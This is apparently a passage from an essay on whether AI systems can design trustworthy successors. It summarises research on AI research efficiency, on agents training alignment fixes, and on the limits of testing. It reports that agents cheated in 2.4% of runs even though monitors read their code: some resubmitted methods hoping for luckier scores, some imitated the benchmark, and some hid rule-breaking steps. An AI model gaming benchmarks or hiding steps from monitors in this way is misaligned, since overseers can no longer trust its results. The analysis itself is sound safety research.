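These experiments improved the code around a language model. Designing the model itself requires deciding which experiments to run on training data and training methods. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems do this. Each system had to solve eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

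The strongest system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the experimental computing time to reach the same results. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best systems had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only about every 15 months.

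Like Russell and Subramanian's theory, the efficiency measure leaves out part of the designer's work. It counts the time experiments spend on the graphics processor, but not the computation a system uses to think about them, apart from an overall limit of 120 hours. That thinking seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the efficiency gain was within the margin of error.

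The systems were weaker at deciding whether an improvement was real. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This is a serious weakness in a designer of successors, because the designer may replace a working version with one that scored better only by chance.

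All eight problems also had a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two of the systems on four of the problems, the systems' efficiency fell by roughly half. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts never attempted this harder version. But designing a general-purpose successor is more like the harder version, since no score captures everything the successor should do.

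None of the 540 AI submissions or the human submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an entirely new component, so this result does not distinguish AI designers from human experts working for the same limited time.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI designers a task closer to choosing a trustworthy successor. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each kind, the agents could measure their progress on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark secret and examined the trained models in longer simulated conversations.

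The leading methods reduced all ten failures on the secret benchmarks, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts.

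When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise. Using several benchmarks for the same failure makes it harder to raise all the scores without changing the underlying behaviour. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, even though monitors read their code. Some resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

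The small models in these experiments were far less capable than the agents that trained them, whereas a worthwhile successor would be more capable than its predecessor. In an early study closer to that case, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored close to the released version on the same ten failures. This is evidence that AI systems can already do part of the work of designing leading models, but the evidence covers only those ten failures.

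### What a passed test is evidence for

An agent that required proof had to reject a successor worth 0.83 because it could not prove that the successor's own proofs were trustworthy. A designer that tests its successors can accept this one, because it needs only a reason to expect good results, and a record of good results can provide that reason. The designer does not have to show that everything the successor proves is true, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

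How strongly a passed test supports installing a successor depends on how likely a bad successor would be to pass it. In the earlier example, installing the unproven successor was worthwhile only if the probability that it was good was above 0.75. Suppose the designer initially puts that probability at 0.5. If good successors always pass the test and bad ones pass a tenth of the time, one pass raises the probability to 0.91. But if a bad successor fails only in situations the test does not include, it passes as reliably as a good one, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many times the successor passes.

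More testing reduces a designer's uncertainty about how its successor will behave in situations like those tested, but not in other kinds of situations. If a successor passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the designer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in situations like those. Suppose, though, that 5% of the situations it will meet are of a kind the designer never tried. The designer can then conclude only that the overall failure rate is below about 6%, since the successor might fail in all of them. More tests of the same sort could bring this bound close to 5%, but never below it.

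As with the chess moves that a spectator could not check, the designer needs a reason to think that the successor behaves the same way in the untried 5%. The best evidence in the experiments above is success on a benchmark that played no part in the design, because a method that had merely adapted to the known tests would probably fail it. Zhang and colleagues had such evidence when the agent bred on SWE-bench also beat the first agent on Polyglot. Chen and colleagues had it from their secret benchmarks. But people who knew what they were looking for wrote both the secret and the known tests.

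A more capable successor will also face a larger share of untested situations. It will attempt things its predecessor could not, which will lead to situations the predecessor never met and had no reason to test.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a series of AI agents that each work with people to make the next one safe. Even if no agent sabotages the work, the research may contain systematic errors that both the people and the agents overlook, because parts of it are hard for anyone to check. In that case, the people wrongly believe that the next agent is safe. Every reviewer agrees and every test result is accurate, but no test covers the fault.
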